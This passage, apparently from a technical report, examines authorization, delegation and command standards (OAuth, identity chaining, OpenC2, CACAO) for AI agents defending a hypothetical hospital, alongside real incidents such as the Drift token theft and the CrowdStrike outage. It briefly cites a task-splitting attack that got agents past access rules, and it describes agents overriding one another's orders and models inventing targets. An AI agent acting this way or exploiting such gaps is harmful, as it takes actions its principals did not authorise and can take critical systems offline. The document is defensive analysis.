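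If the provider uses impersonation, the hospital's log is little better than with a shared account. With delegation, the log can show the analyst and the agent separately.

Agents also delegate to one another. If the provider's triage agent calls its containment agent, the token can list the triage agent as an earlier actor, nested inside the "act" claim. Under the standard, hosts must ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to grant access. The hospital can therefore record that the triage agent started the request, but it cannot refuse a request because the nested entry lists an agent it distrusts.

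Several drafts try to improve on this. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) finds that the standard has no common rules for preserving or checking a chain of actors, and proposes six variants that differ partly in how much of the chain the host may see. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a verifiable record of each delegation. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) aims for a consistent way to describe actors across different kinds of token. DeCock quotes one count of more than 70 individual drafts proposed to the IETF's OAuth group. A hospital that built its audit logs around one of these drafts today might have to rebuild the logs later.

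### A grant from the provider to the hospital

The provider and the hospital each run an authorization server, and neither server's tokens are valid at the other organization. They form two trust domains, a trust domain being a set of systems that accept credentials from the same issuer. Schwenkschuster and colleagues describe how a client can cross from one domain to another, a method known as identity chaining. At 2:10, the provider's agent would take these steps:

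1. It finds the address of the hospital's authorization server.
2. It sends its own token to the provider's authorization server and asks for a grant addressed to the hospital.
3. The provider's authorization server checks the request and returns a signed grant.
4. The agent presents the grant to the hospital's authorization server.
5. The hospital's authorization server checks the signature, applies the hospital's own rules and issues an access token.
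6. The agent attaches the access token to its request to the control software.

The grant is a JSON Web Token, a list of claims with a digital signature that reveals any alteration. Without the signature, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.provider.example",
  "sub": "oncall@provider.example",
  "act": { "sub": "containment-agent-7" },
  "aud": "https://auth.hospital.example",
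  "scope": "logs.read internet.block server.isolate",
  "jti": "night-case-4821",
  "iat": 1796091000,
  "exp": 1796091060
}
```

The claims "iss" and "aud" identify the issuer and the intended recipient. The subject, "sub", is the provider's on-call analyst, for whom the agent is working. The identifier "jti" lets the hospital reject a second use of the same grant. The last two lines give the times of issue and expiry in seconds since the start of 1970. This grant lasts one minute, starting at 2:10 on December 1, 2026.

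The hospital's authorization server does not simply copy the grant into its access token:

| Claim | Grant from the provider | Access token from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Provider's authorization server | Hospital's authorization server |
| Subject | oncall@provider.example | provider-analyst-04 |
| Actor | containment-agent-7 | containment-agent-7 |
| Audience | Hospital's authorization server | Control software |
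| Scope | `logs.read internet.block server.isolate` | `logs.read internet.block` |
| Lifetime | 1 minute | 5 minutes |

The subject changes because the hospital knows the analyst under a different account name. The scope no longer includes full isolation because the hospital requires a telephone call for it. The actor stays the same only because the two organizations agreed to keep it. Schwenkschuster and colleagues let authorization servers add, remove or change claims but do not define a format for the claims that cross between organizations.

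They also recommend addressing each grant to a single authorization server. Otherwise the hospital's server could present the provider's grant to the vendor's server and obtain access there in the provider's name.

The method depends on arrangements that people make beforehand. The hospital must know which public key belongs to the provider, and both must mean the same thing by `internet.block`. They must also decide how much to reveal. Schwenkschuster and colleagues advise sending only the data the recipient needs, and DeCock describes a companion draft for removing details of the sender's internal systems. But a hospital investigating a mistake may want those details. The provider could send a pseudonym for each agent and keep a record of which agent each pseudonym refers to.

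The token's lifetime limits when the agent can send commands, but the effects of those commands can outlast it. If the agent blocks the server's internet traffic at 2:10, the block remains after the token expires at 2:15. Enforcing the 60-minute limit in the hospital's permissions table would require a timer in the control software. The token would also not prevent the reconnection at 2:16, because the hospital's own agent never sees the token.

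Identity chaining is close to becoming a standard. The IETF's steering group has approved the draft from Schwenkschuster and colleagues, which was waiting for an editor in August 2026. Identity chaining doesn't work for an agent whose operator the host has never dealt with, because the two organizations haven't exchanged keys. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes decentralized identifiers for such cases. An agent creates one from its own cryptographic key, without a shared registrar, and can then prove that it controls the key. The host learns that two visits came from the holder of the same key, but it needs a credential from someone it trusts to learn which organization holds that key.

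### Applications that share a sign-on

Identity chaining leaves many details for each pair of organizations to settle. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) specifies them for one common situation, where two applications already use the same identity provider to sign users in. The industry calls this pattern Cross-App Access.

Suppose the hospital's staff use one hospital login for both the security provider's console and the vendor's ordering software. Before deciding on isolation, the duty manager wants the console to show which wards have orders waiting. In an ordinary OAuth connection, the manager would approve the link on a consent screen, and the link would not be visible to the hospital's identity provider. Under the draft, the console sends proof of the manager's login to the identity provider, which checks the rules set by the hospital's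 administrators and issues a grant addressed to the vendor. The console exchanges that grant for an access token at the vendor's authorization server.

The hospital thus gains control over a connection between two companies that have no contract with each other. The console still needs its own registration with the vendor, which can refuse or narrow the grant. The tradeoff is that the duty manager can no longer decline on a consent screen, because the administrators have already decided for everyone.

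Parecki and colleagues list AI agents that use outside tools among the intended uses of their draft. The draft allows a client to submit a token for the agent, but it does not define how to check that token or whether the agent should appear in the grant. Two products could both follow the draft and still leave only the duty manager's name in the vendor's log. Parecki and colleagues also warn that a client could overstate an agent's authority by pairing a valid user's token with an unrelated agent's token. They last revised the draft in May 2026, and it remains with the working group.

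### Delegation can only narrow authority

Nobody can delegate a right they do not have. To write this as a rule, let each permission be a combination of an action, a system and a period, and let *A*₀ be the set of permissions that the resource owner holds. If *A*₁ is what the owner delegates, *A*₂ what the recipient passes on, and so forth, then at every step *i*:

*A*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *A*ᵢ

On the medication server, for a fixed period, the sets might be:

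- The hospital's own authority: *A*₀ = {read logs, block internet, isolate, patch, restart}
- The contract with the provider: *A*₁ = {read logs, block internet, isolate after a call}
- The access token at 2:10, before any call: *A*₂ = {read logs, block internet}

Schwenkschuster and colleagues apply the rule to token exchange by requiring the authorization server to verify that the requested scopes carry no more privilege than the original ones. That comparison is easy when both lists use the same names, but harder between organizations, where `server.contain` might mean a partial block to the provider and full isolation to the hospital. Ibrahim and Li accept that each field has to define for itself which scopes are narrower than others.

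A client can also receive more than it needs because of how OAuth combines requests. If it asks for a set of scopes *S* at a set of targets *T*, RFC 8693 treats the request as covering every pair in *S* × *T*. Suppose the provider's agent wants to read logs on the medication server and isolate an office laptop. If it puts both in one request, it asks for four permissions:

{read, isolate} × {medication server, laptop}

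One of the four is permission to isolate the medication server. Two separate requests would avoid this. Another IETF standard, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a client specify which action it wants on which system. The draft on human approval requires this standard, and Parecki and colleagues support it as an option.

Narrowing limits each permission separately, so permitted actions can still combine to cause harm, as they did at the hospital. Tallam cites an attack that splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts and succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* also notes that the right to read a document need not include the right to transmit it. If the provider's language model runs on another company's computers, the agent needs permission both to read the hospital's logs and to send them there.

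### Two formal proposals

Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, argue that tokens are too static for agents that keep delegating to one another. They store delegations as relations in a graph, such as "Alice delegates to Planner", and consult the graph before each action. Their main theorem states that if the system lets an agent use a permission on an object, three things must be true:

- Some human has that permission on the object.
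- An unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that human to the agent.
- The agent has an active session in a part of the organization that covers the object.

The paper also proves that adding agents leaves existing users' permissions unchanged. As a corollary, the agent loses access at the next check if no combination of human, chain and session still meets all three conditions.

The theorem guarantees that an agent's permission goes back to a human who has it, but not that each delegation was narrower than the one before, as the narrowing rule requires. It also does not connect the agent's current task to the human whose permission it uses. Suppose two hospitals delegate to the same agent at a security provider, and the agent has active sessions at both. While working on the first hospital's case, it could pass a check on the second hospital's server, because someone there delegated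 to it. The agent would then be a confused deputy, and all three conditions would hold. The provider could avoid this by using a separate agent identity for each client.

Ibrahim and Li tested the speed of their system on synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 relations. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds, fast enough for interactive use. In the largest cases, the mean time was a little over twice that of the same system without agents, because a few checks were slow. They did not test whether the system stops attacks.

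The design assumes one central trust domain and a control point that intercepts every action. A hospital could use it for its own server. If the hospital's intrusion detector ended the vendor's session when an investigation began, the control point would refuse the patch at 2:25. But either the provider would have to report its own agents and their delegations to the hospital's graph, or the two organizations would have to connect separate graphs, which the theorem does not cover.

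In *Authorization Propagation*, Tallam treats a task as a graph of steps in which agents fetch, pass on and combine data, and asks whether authority remains valid throughout. Even without an attacker, authority can grow as agents delegate, separately permitted data can reveal something forbidden when combined, and permissions can change while the task is running. From these three problems, Tallam derives seven requirements, including a separate identity for every agent, a check at every data retrieval, and a record from which a reviewer can reconstruct the whole task. The paper doesn't prove any theorems or test any products.

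The evidence for them is three failures in one company's AI platform:

- When the software failed to tie a user's session to a particular workspace, it fell back to a general login with wider access.
- Another part of the platform reported that a user had entered a workspace even when that tie had failed.
- Add-on programs could present valid credentials although nobody had verified how their makers had built them.

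Tallam acknowledges that three cases from a single system cannot show how common such failures are. The first would be serious at a security provider, where the same fallback could turn a session for one hospital into a session for every client. The engineers fixed the error by making the request fail whenever the tie to the workspace fails. Ibrahim and Li's theorem assumes the graph's entries are true, so it would not have caught the error if the software had written the wrong session into the graph.

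### What the agent protocols leave open

Agents from different companies increasingly communicate through two common protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different makers find and message one another. Both rely on existing web security for authorization.

Authorization is optional in the November 2025 version of MCP and is based on OAuth 2.1, an update of OAuth 2.0. A server that uses authorization must check that each token names that server as the recipient, and must not forward the client's token to another service. These rules prevent one way a server can become a confused deputy, but they don't define what each scope means or determine whether a particular action fits the user's task. Ibrahim and Li observe that OAuth 2.1 treats delegation and scopes the same way OAuth 2.0 does.

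In the A2A protocol, each agent publishes a card that describes its skills and the login methods it accepts. Callers obtain their credentials outside the protocol, and the receiving agent's operator decides what they may do. If the provider's agent used A2A to ask the hospital's agent to leave the medication server isolated, the protocol would carry the message and help establish who sent it, but the hospital would still need its own rule on whether to obey.

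Operators therefore have to provide much of the protection themselves. Tallam cites a threat analysis of more than 177,000 MCP tools in which no single defence covered more than 34% of the threats. NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, but its project on agent identity and authorization is still at the comment stage.

### Revoking a credential

Many hosts check only a token's signature and expiry time, so a token keeps working until it expires even if someone has withdrawn the permission behind it. If an agent acts once every *d* seconds and its token has *T* seconds left, the agent can take *T*/*d* more actions. The table assumes one action every two seconds.

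| Time left on the token | Further actions |
|---|---|
| 1 minute, as in an example from Schwenkschuster and colleagues | 30 |
| 5 minutes, as in the hospital's sample token | 150 |
| 1 hour | 1,800 |
| 24 hours, as in an example from Parecki and colleagues | 43,200 |

In the 24-hour example, the grant that the client exchanges for the access token lasts only five minutes, so a short grant does not guarantee a short period of access. The hospital can instead check the token with its authorization server on every request. This stops the agent at its next action, but it adds a query to each request and makes the control software depend on another server.

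Revocation is less reliable across organizations. Under RFC 8693, exchanging a token does not tightly link the old token to the new one, and whether a revocation carries over depends on the implementation. If the provider ends the analyst's session at 2:12, the hospital's access token may keep working until 2:15. For this reason, Schwenkschuster and colleagues advise the second organization not to issue refresh tokens. The agent could use a refresh token from the hospital to get new access tokens after the provider had shut it out.

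Tallam reports a proposal by Vladyslav Parakhin to limit tokens by number of actions instead of by time. With a time limit, a faster agent can take more unauthorized actions before its token expires, whereas a limit of *n* actions caps them at *n* whatever the agent's speed. Parakhin calculates a 120-fold reduction, which in the one-hour example would mean 15 actions instead of 1,800. The agent would then have to renew its permission every 30 seconds, so an outage at the authorization server would soon stop it. An action limit works well against an agent that copies patient records one at a time, but it does little against one that isolates the wrong server, because that takes only one command.

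Organizations can also notify each other when they withdraw access. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, defines messages for events such as a revoked session or a changed credential. DeCock describes a narrower version intended to make products from different makers work together. The foundation's members were due to vote on that version by October 10, 2026. The hospital could subscribe to such messages from its provider, but it would get no warning of a theft the provider had not noticed.

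Revoking one authorization may not stop an agent that has several. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that lets a shared agent keep its access as long as one independent chain of authorization remains. If both the hospital's IT department and its security office authorized the provider's agent, a duty manager who cancels only one authorization has not stopped it. Revoking access in the middle of a task can also leave a system down. If the vendor's agent loses its token after shutting down the ordering database for an update, it cannot start the database again.

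### The Salesloft Drift breach

The breach of Drift, Salesloft's chat agent for company websites, is a clear case of stolen delegated authority. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep their sales and support records. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift to export data from these customers' Salesforce accounts between August 8 and at least August 18, 2025. Google estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organizations.

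Mandiant, the Google-owned security company that Salesloft hired to investigate, traced the attack to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code. The attackers had access to that account between March and June and later took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift.

The customers had authorized Drift to read their records, but nobody had authorized these exports. The stolen tokens let the attackers act as Drift without breaking into Salesforce or learning any customer's password. Tokens tied to a private key would have been harder to misuse, unless the attackers had also found the keys in the same place. Short-lived access tokens alone would have helped little against an attacker who also held refresh tokens.

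Revoking the tokens stopped further exports through Drift, but it could not recover the data already taken. The attackers searched the exported records for passwords and access keys to other cloud services. Revoking Drift's tokens did not cancel these credentials, so each affected company then had to find and replace any that its staff had written in support cases.

A security provider whose agents hold standing tokens for hundreds of clients would be a similar target, and its tokens might let a thief isolate servers as well as read records. Identity chaining would reduce the number of long-lived tokens worth stealing. The provider's signing key would then be the main target, since anyone who had it could issue new grants in the provider's name. A hospital that learned the key had been stolen would have to stop trusting it, which would also shut out the provider's real agents, possibly in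 the middle of an attack.

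## Command standards, playbooks and failures of interoperability

Even if the hospital's authorization server gives the provider's agent a valid token, the control software must still be able to interpret the agent's request. A hospital's firewall, server software and backup system may come from different makers, each with its own commands. Interoperability means that such products can exchange data and commands and interpret them the same way. OASIS, an industry standards body, publishes the STIX, TAXII, OpenC2 and CACAO specifications for this purpose.

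### Threat data, commands and playbooks

STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a format for describing threats, including details such as the network address an intruder uses. TAXII is a protocol for sending those descriptions between organizations over the web. Both grew out of specifications from the US Department of Homeland Security, and OASIS made version 2.1 of each a full standard in June 2021 (OASIS, 2021). The provider could use them to warn the hospital about an address, but the hospital would still have to decide how to respond.

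OpenC2 (Open Command and Control) is a language for carrying out decisions about how to respond to an attack. It began in a forum that the US National Security Agency facilitated, according to the OASIS committee responsible for it. The committee's *Open Command and Control (OpenC2) Language Specification Version 1.0* (2019) calls such a language "necessary but insufficient" for a coordinated response, since someone must still detect the attack and choose what to do.

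The details below come from the May 2024 draft of version 2.0. Each command has one action and one target. There are 20 actions, including `deny`, `contain`, `restore` and `cancel`. Makers can add new kinds of target but no new actions. At 2:10, the provider's agent could send this order to isolate the medication server:

```json
{
  "headers": {
    "request_id": "isolate-4821",
    "created": 1796091000000,
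    "from": "containment-agent-7@provider.example",
    "to": ["control@hospital.example"]
  },
  "body": { "openc2": { "request": {
    "action": "contain",
    "target": { "device": { "hostname": "medication.hospital.example" } },
    "args": {
      "duration": 1800000,
      "response_requested": "complete",
      "comment": "Suspected intruder, case 4821"
    }
  } } }
}
```

The duration is 30 minutes, in milliseconds. The control software replies with a status code when it has finished, such as 200 for success.

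CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations) is a format for whole playbooks. A CACAO playbook is a file of steps that can branch, repeat or run in parallel. The same isolation could be one step in it:

```json
"action--isolate-server": {
  "type": "action",
  "name": "Isolate the medication server",
  "owner": "identity--security-provider",
  "agent": "http-api--hospital-control",
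  "timeout": 60000,
  "commands": [{
    "type": "openc2-http",
    "command": "POST /openc2 HTTP/1.1",
    "content_b64": "(the OpenC2 order above, encoded as text)"
  }],
  "on_success": "action--tell-duty-manager",
  "on_failure": "action--phone-analyst"
}
```

Real identifiers are longer and end in a random number. In CACAO, an "agent" is whatever executes the commands, which may be a device or a person. In this example, the agent is the hospital's control software, and the provider's AI agent appears in the step only inside the encoded order.

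### Three levels of failure

An order can fail because the receiver cannot read it, interprets it differently than the sender intended, or cannot tell whether the sender has the right to give it.

An unreadable command is the easiest failure to notice, because the receiver can return an error. OpenC2 has separate error codes for malformed and unsupported commands. It also requires every receiver to answer a query about the versions and functions it supports, so the provider can check them before an emergency.

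Small inconsistencies in a standard can still cause trouble. An example in OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0* is labeled "cacao-2.1", but the specification's rules accept only "cacao-2.0", so a strict receiver would reject it. In *From Legacy to Standard*, Akbari Gurabi, Nitz and colleagues (2025) also found discrepancies between the CACAO specification and the official schemas that software uses to check playbooks.

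A difference in meaning is harder to notice, because the receiver may report success. OASIS defines `contain` as isolating something "so that it cannot modify or access assets or processes". Suppose the medication server copies its data to a backup system at 2:30 every night. Under a literal reading, containing the server cuts both the backup link and the connection the provider's agent uses to investigate. Another maker might leave both open and still call the server contained. An open backup link could let the intruder destroy the backups, but if the link were closed, the hospital would miss that night's copy.

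Differing interpretations of `restore`, defined as "Return a system to a previously known state", could cause more damage. One product might reconnect the server, while another might replace its disk with yesterday's copy and erase the day's medication orders.

OpenC2 reduces this ambiguity with profiles, which are supplementary documents for particular kinds of product, such as packet filters. But a command doesn't have to name a profile. If the provider leaves it out, the receiver carries out the command under every profile that supports it. One `contain` could then isolate the server twice, in the firewall and in the software on the machine, and someone who didn't know this might lift only one and leave the server offline.

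CACAO's numerical ratings are easy to misread because 1 is the highest priority but the lowest severity or impact.

The last kind of failure concerns authority. In OpenC2, OASIS assumes that someone has already decided that the action is warranted, and that the sender and receiver are authenticated and authorized. The `from` field holds only one value, which can identify either the creator of a message or the authority for carrying it out. If the provider's agent writes the order and the hospital's duty manager approves it, the field can identify only one of them.

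Senders should sign messages that no other mechanism protects, but the draft does not cover how a receiver finds the right key. A valid signature proves only that the provider sent the order, not that the hospital allows the provider to isolate this server. The control software can refuse an order as unauthorized or forbidden, but it must base that decision on something other than the signature, such as an OAuth token sent with the same web request.

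CACAO allows one party to countersign another's playbook, so the hospital could review the provider's playbook and record its pre-authorization in the file by countersigning. Any later change to the steps would invalidate the signatures. The control software would still need a rule about whose countersignature to require.

### Fields that exist and fields that are missing

The table compares what the two standards offer for four questions that arose on the hospital's server.

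| Question | OpenC2 2.0 draft | CACAO 2.0 | Missing from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may give the order? | `from`, optional signature | `owner` of a step, signatures and countersignatures | The grant behind the order and the person who approved it |
| How long does it last? | `start_time`, `stop_time`, `duration` | `valid_from` and `valid_until` for a playbook, `delay` and `timeout` for a step | A time to review an order that stays in force |
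| How can someone undo it? | `cancel` | Remediation playbooks, `on_failure` steps | A link from an action to its reversal, and who may order the reversal |
| What if it conflicts with another order? | No field | `priority` of a playbook | A marker for orders in force and a rule for which one wins |

An OpenC2 command ends automatically at its time limit, or lasts indefinitely if it has none. A single command therefore cannot express the hospital's 30-minute limit on full isolation, which should trigger a phone call, not a reconnection. A CACAO playbook can come closer by isolating the server with no time limit, waiting 30 minutes and then alerting the duty manager.

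A sender can undo an order by using `cancel` with the order's identifier. The definition, "Invalidate a previously issued Action", does not specify whether the receiver should also reconnect a machine it has already isolated. In CACAO, OASIS acknowledges that a remediation playbook may need to undo earlier measures but leaves the method to whoever writes and runs the playbooks.

The largest gap is in handling conflicting orders. Suppose all three agents at the hospital had used OpenC2, with the provider's agent sending `contain` at 2:10, the hospital's agent sending `allow` at 2:16, and the vendor's agent sending `update` at 2:25. Each order would be well formed and come from a sender with a valid credential, so the control software could carry out all three.

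The hospital's agent could not have learned of the isolation through OpenC2's mandatory query either, because the response lists what a device can do, not which orders are in force. The draft includes a one-way notification message that could announce a server's isolation, but it defines no common fields for such a message. CACAO's priority number does not determine which playbook takes precedence, because each author assigns it subjectively, so the provider and the vendor could both give their playbooks a priority of 1.

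Both standards allow extensions, so the hospital could fill the gap itself. Its control software could keep a register of every order in force, listing the sender, the reason, the review time and the person who may lift it. At 2:16, the software would refuse the `allow` command and explain why in the reply's free-text field. An agent with a language model could read that explanation and call the duty manager.

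### Tests and adoption

STIX and TAXII are the most established of the four. OASIS (2021) published a 159-page draft of interoperability tests for STIX. OASIS's *TAXII 2.1 Interoperability Test Document Version 1.0* covers both the software that requests threat data and the server that supplies it, including authentication and authorization. These documents define how makers can show that their products work together, but they do not report how many have done so. A product could pass the TAXII tests without being able to isolate a machine.

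Links between the standards have been harder to establish. An early version of STIX 2.1 let a recommended course of action point to a CACAO playbook. A participant on an OASIS mailing list explained that the committee removed this link at the last minute because too few implementations had verified it. A provider could therefore send the hospital a threat description and a playbook, each in standard form, but would need an extension to connect them.

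CACAO 2.0 became a committee specification in November 2023, a stage below the full standards that STIX and TAXII had reached. According to the specification, organizations will rarely be able to use a shared playbook without changing it to fit their own systems. This is more realistic than OASIS's promotional material, which describes CACAO playbooks as "fully interoperable", because a playbook written for one hospital's firewall contains commands that another hospital's firewall may not support.

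Some software can run these playbooks. The Dutch research organization TNO offers SOARCA, an open-source program for research and experiments that supports both CACAO 2.0 and OpenC2. In March 2026, the software company Knogin documented support for both in its Argus product. These programs are weak evidence of adoption, because they do not show that hospitals and their providers exchange playbooks.

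### Language models as translators

Most playbooks are either documents for people or files in one product's format. Akbari Gurabi and colleagues tested whether language models could convert them to CACAO. They used 40 structured playbooks from three products, Phantom, Fortinet and Demisto, and translated ten of them by hand for comparison. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B.

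The researchers divided each translation into four tasks: the general description, the list of steps, the details of each step, and the variables. A program checked each result against the CACAO format. Better prompts, including excerpts from the specification, cut format errors by 73% on average across the models. Asking for the whole playbook at once tripled the errors. When the researchers sent the error messages back to the models up to five times, the two OpenAI models made almost no format errors.

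A playbook in the correct format can still have the wrong steps. To measure this, Akbari Gurabi and colleagues counted the steps and connections that they would have to add, remove or change to match the hand translation. They divided that count by all the steps and connections in both versions. GPT-4o scored about 0.15, the best result. If each version had ten steps and ten connections, that would mean six corrections:

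0.15 × (20 + 20) = 6

Six errors could be enough to reverse what happens when the duty manager refuses an isolation.

These figures also exclude the most dangerous mistakes, such as isolating the wrong machine, because the researchers did not translate the agents, targets or commands. They warn that a model can invent values when pressed to complete every field, and an invented target could take the wrong server offline.

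Playbooks can also reveal how an organization defends itself. The researchers recommend processing sensitive playbooks with a model on the organization's own computers, but the model they ran locally, Llama, matched the original workflows least closely.

Models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, so a current one would probably make fewer errors. An agent with a current model may not need a translation, because it can read a playbook in ordinary English. The agent is then less likely to receive orders it can't read, but "isolate the server" is at least as ambiguous in English as `contain` is in OpenC2. The hospital would also still have to check the sender's authority.

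### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

Two parts of a single company's product can also disagree about a message. CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is the program that protects each customer's machine. CrowdStrike updates its code with new versions of the sensor, and separately sends small files with patterns for recognizing new attacks. The company calls these files Rapid Response Content. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a mismatch between the two:

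1. In February 2024, a new sensor version added a template for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The template's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
2. In testing and in the first few updates, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor did not need to read the missing value.
3. On July 19, CrowdStrike sent two new patterns, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. A validation program checked them against the definition, which listed 21 fields, and approved them.
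4. The sensor tried to read a 21st value and reached past the end of its list into other memory. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole machine.

The CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows systems and disrupted airlines, hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, according to Techzine's *One expected input field too many was reason for Crowdstrike BSOD*. About 99% of Windows sensors were back online by July 29.

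The definition required 21 input values, but the code supplied 20. Accounts of this mismatch can seem to contradict each other because they describe it from different sides. Techzine describes a sensor that expected 21 inputs and got 20, while in CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the sensor expected 20 and the update provided 21.

Of the three levels, only meaning failed. The sensors could read the file, and it came from the company that normally sent such files, but the people who wrote the patterns used a different definition from the code that ran them. The validation program missed the mismatch because it checked the patterns against the writers' definition. A hospital that checks an OpenC2 command only against the published format runs the same risk if its firewall departs from that format. Running the command on the actual firewall, or on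 a copy of it, is a more reliable test.

CrowdStrike had stress-tested the template with one test pattern but did not test every later pattern in the sensor itself. It also did not release this content in stages, so a fault could reach customers everywhere before the company saw its effects on a small group. Microsoft's certification program tested new sensor versions only with the pattern files that existed at the time, so it could not catch an error in a file that CrowdStrike wrote months later.

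By August 2024, CrowdStrike had made or scheduled several changes:

- Its build tools now check that a template's definition matches the number of values in the code.
- The sensor checks the length of its list before reading from it.
- Staff test each template with specific values in every field, and test each new pattern before release.
- New patterns go to a small group of machines first, then to larger groups, with a pause to look for crashes or false alarms.
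- Customers can choose where and when they receive these updates.

The company also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code. Customer control over updates affects authority as well as reliability, and Delta's lawsuit over the outage includes a dispute about whether the airline had authorized the update. The hospital could now have its office laptops receive new patterns before its medication server, but the server would lack protection against the newest attacks during the delay.

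### Whether common standards spread mistakes faster

The CrowdStrike outage gives some support to the objection that, if products from every maker obey the same commands, one mistaken command could affect them all. Machines with other companies' security software did not receive CrowdStrike's faulty file, so differences between products limited the damage. An OpenC2 message can list many recipients, and hundreds of hospitals could adopt the same CACAO playbook, so an error in either could affect many systems.

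A shared playbook is also difficult to withdraw. Only its creator can revoke it, and OASIS does not define what recipients must do when that happens. A hospital that adapts a playbook to its own systems must give its version a new identifier, so the creator's revocation does not cover that version. OASIS recommends, but does not require, that the hospital's version refer to the original.

But CrowdStrike used its own format, and its mistake still reached millions of machines, so avoiding common standards would not prevent a large provider from making a similar mistake. A common language could also speed up a correction, because the provider could send the same `cancel` command to every product instead of waiting for each hospital's staff to find the right setting.

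The number of machines that one sender can change at once matters more than the command language. Suppose a security provider with 500 hospital clients writes a rule to isolate any server that contacts a certain address. The address turns out to belong to a harmless update service that every client's medication server uses. If the provider releases the rule to all 500 at once, every hospital loses its medication system. If it releases the rule to five clients, then 50, then the rest, waiting ten minutes between stages, it may find the error while only five hospitals are affected.

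Because of these pauses, the last 445 clients wait 20 minutes for protection, about two-thirds of the reported average breakout time of 29 minutes. A provider facing a fast attack might reasonably shorten the pauses, but it would have less time to notice a mistake.

Staged release cannot help with an order to isolate one server, so the hospital has to rely on its own limits. OpenC2 lets a receiver announce the maximum number of commands it accepts per minute. If the hospital's control software accepted two per minute, a faulty agent could isolate at most 42 machines in the 21 minutes of the example. The same limit would slow the agent during a real attack on hundreds of machines, so the hospital would need someone with the authority to raise it.

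## Cases where defenders disrupted one another or third parties

Defenders disrupted one another and third parties long before any of them used AI agents. Four cases between 2003 and 2020 are documented well enough to show who acted, on what authority, whom they failed to tell, what broke, and who repaired it. People chose the targets in all but the earliest case, in which a program spread between machines with nobody directing it.

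### Welchia (2003)

In the week of August 11, 2003, a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched about a month earlier. A week later, an unknown author released a second worm, Welchia, to clean up after the first. According to UC Davis' notice to its computer users, *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm*, Welchia entered Windows machines that lacked the patch, tried to remove Blaster and then installed the patch. It also set up a small file server on each machine and restarted the machine without warning. It would reportedly delete itself on January 1, 2004.

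The Welchia worm searched for new machines by sending large numbers of ICMP messages, which computers use to check whether another machine is reachable. Many infected machines doing this at once could overload a network. Rowe (2003), who helped run technology services at Oakland University in Michigan, reported an ICMP storm that "effectively stopped all traffic" there, on top of the effects of a power cut. The security company Symantec complained that Welchia was keeping administrators from cleaning up after Blaster, according to ITWeb's *Symantec security response upgrades W32.Welchia.Worm to level four threat* (2003).

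Some of Welchia's best-documented damage was to the US Navy, where it brought web services on 50,000 PCs almost to a standstill (Route Fifty, *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl*, 2003). Earlier patches had caused problems, so Navy staff tested each one thoroughly, and they were preparing to install this one when Welchia arrived. Captain Chris Christopher, a deputy director of the network, said the Navy had been "erring on the side of caution". Welchia's author overrode that caution without knowing what the Navy ran on its machines. The software vendor's agent does something similar when it patches the hospital's server at 2:25, although the vendor at least has a support contract.

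Christopher called the result an "unintentional denial-of-service attack" in Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003). But according to IT World Canada, the Navy said in an official statement that the worm had affected only the unclassified part of the network and that earlier reports of the network going offline were wrong.

The Navy, its contractor EDS and Symantec made the repairs. EDS began installing Symantec's detection file within minutes of its release, but many machines were already infected, according to Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm* (2003). Nobody could ask the worm's author for help, and the worm was not due to delete itself for more than four months. When Welchia later got into the State Department's network, staff cut communications between domestic and overseas offices while they disinfected the network (InternetNews' *Welchia Hits State Department Computers*).

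Some people had argued for "defensive worms" because such worms could reach machines whose owners never install patches. Weaver (2003), a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote on the Bugtraq security mailing list that Welchia should be the "final nail in the coffin" for the idea. A slower worm might not have overloaded the networks, but it would still have restarted machines without asking their owners, who might have been using them for something that could not be interrupted. Weaver also noted that the Navy had outsourced at least part of its network operations to EDS, and that the press report he cited did not make clear who was responsible for administering the machines.

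### Citadel (2013)

Criminals used the Citadel malware to steal online banking details. It ran on botnets, which are networks of infected computers controlled from a criminal's server. On June 5, 2013, Microsoft technicians and US Marshals seized servers at data centres in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. With the FBI's help, Microsoft also worked with registrars and response teams in 87 countries to take over the domain names of 1,452 Citadel botnets, according to eWeek's *Microsoft, FBI Shutter Citadel Botnets Seeking to End $500M Crime Spree*. A federal court in North Carolina had approved the US part of the operation.

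Microsoft pointed the domains at a sinkhole, a server that records the time and the network address of every computer that contacts it. *Sinkholes and Internet Hygiene* (abuse.ch, 2018) explains the technique. An infected computer regularly contacts certain domains for instructions, so a defender who controls one of those domains can direct the traffic to their own sinkhole. Internet providers and national response teams use the records to warn the owners of infected computers.

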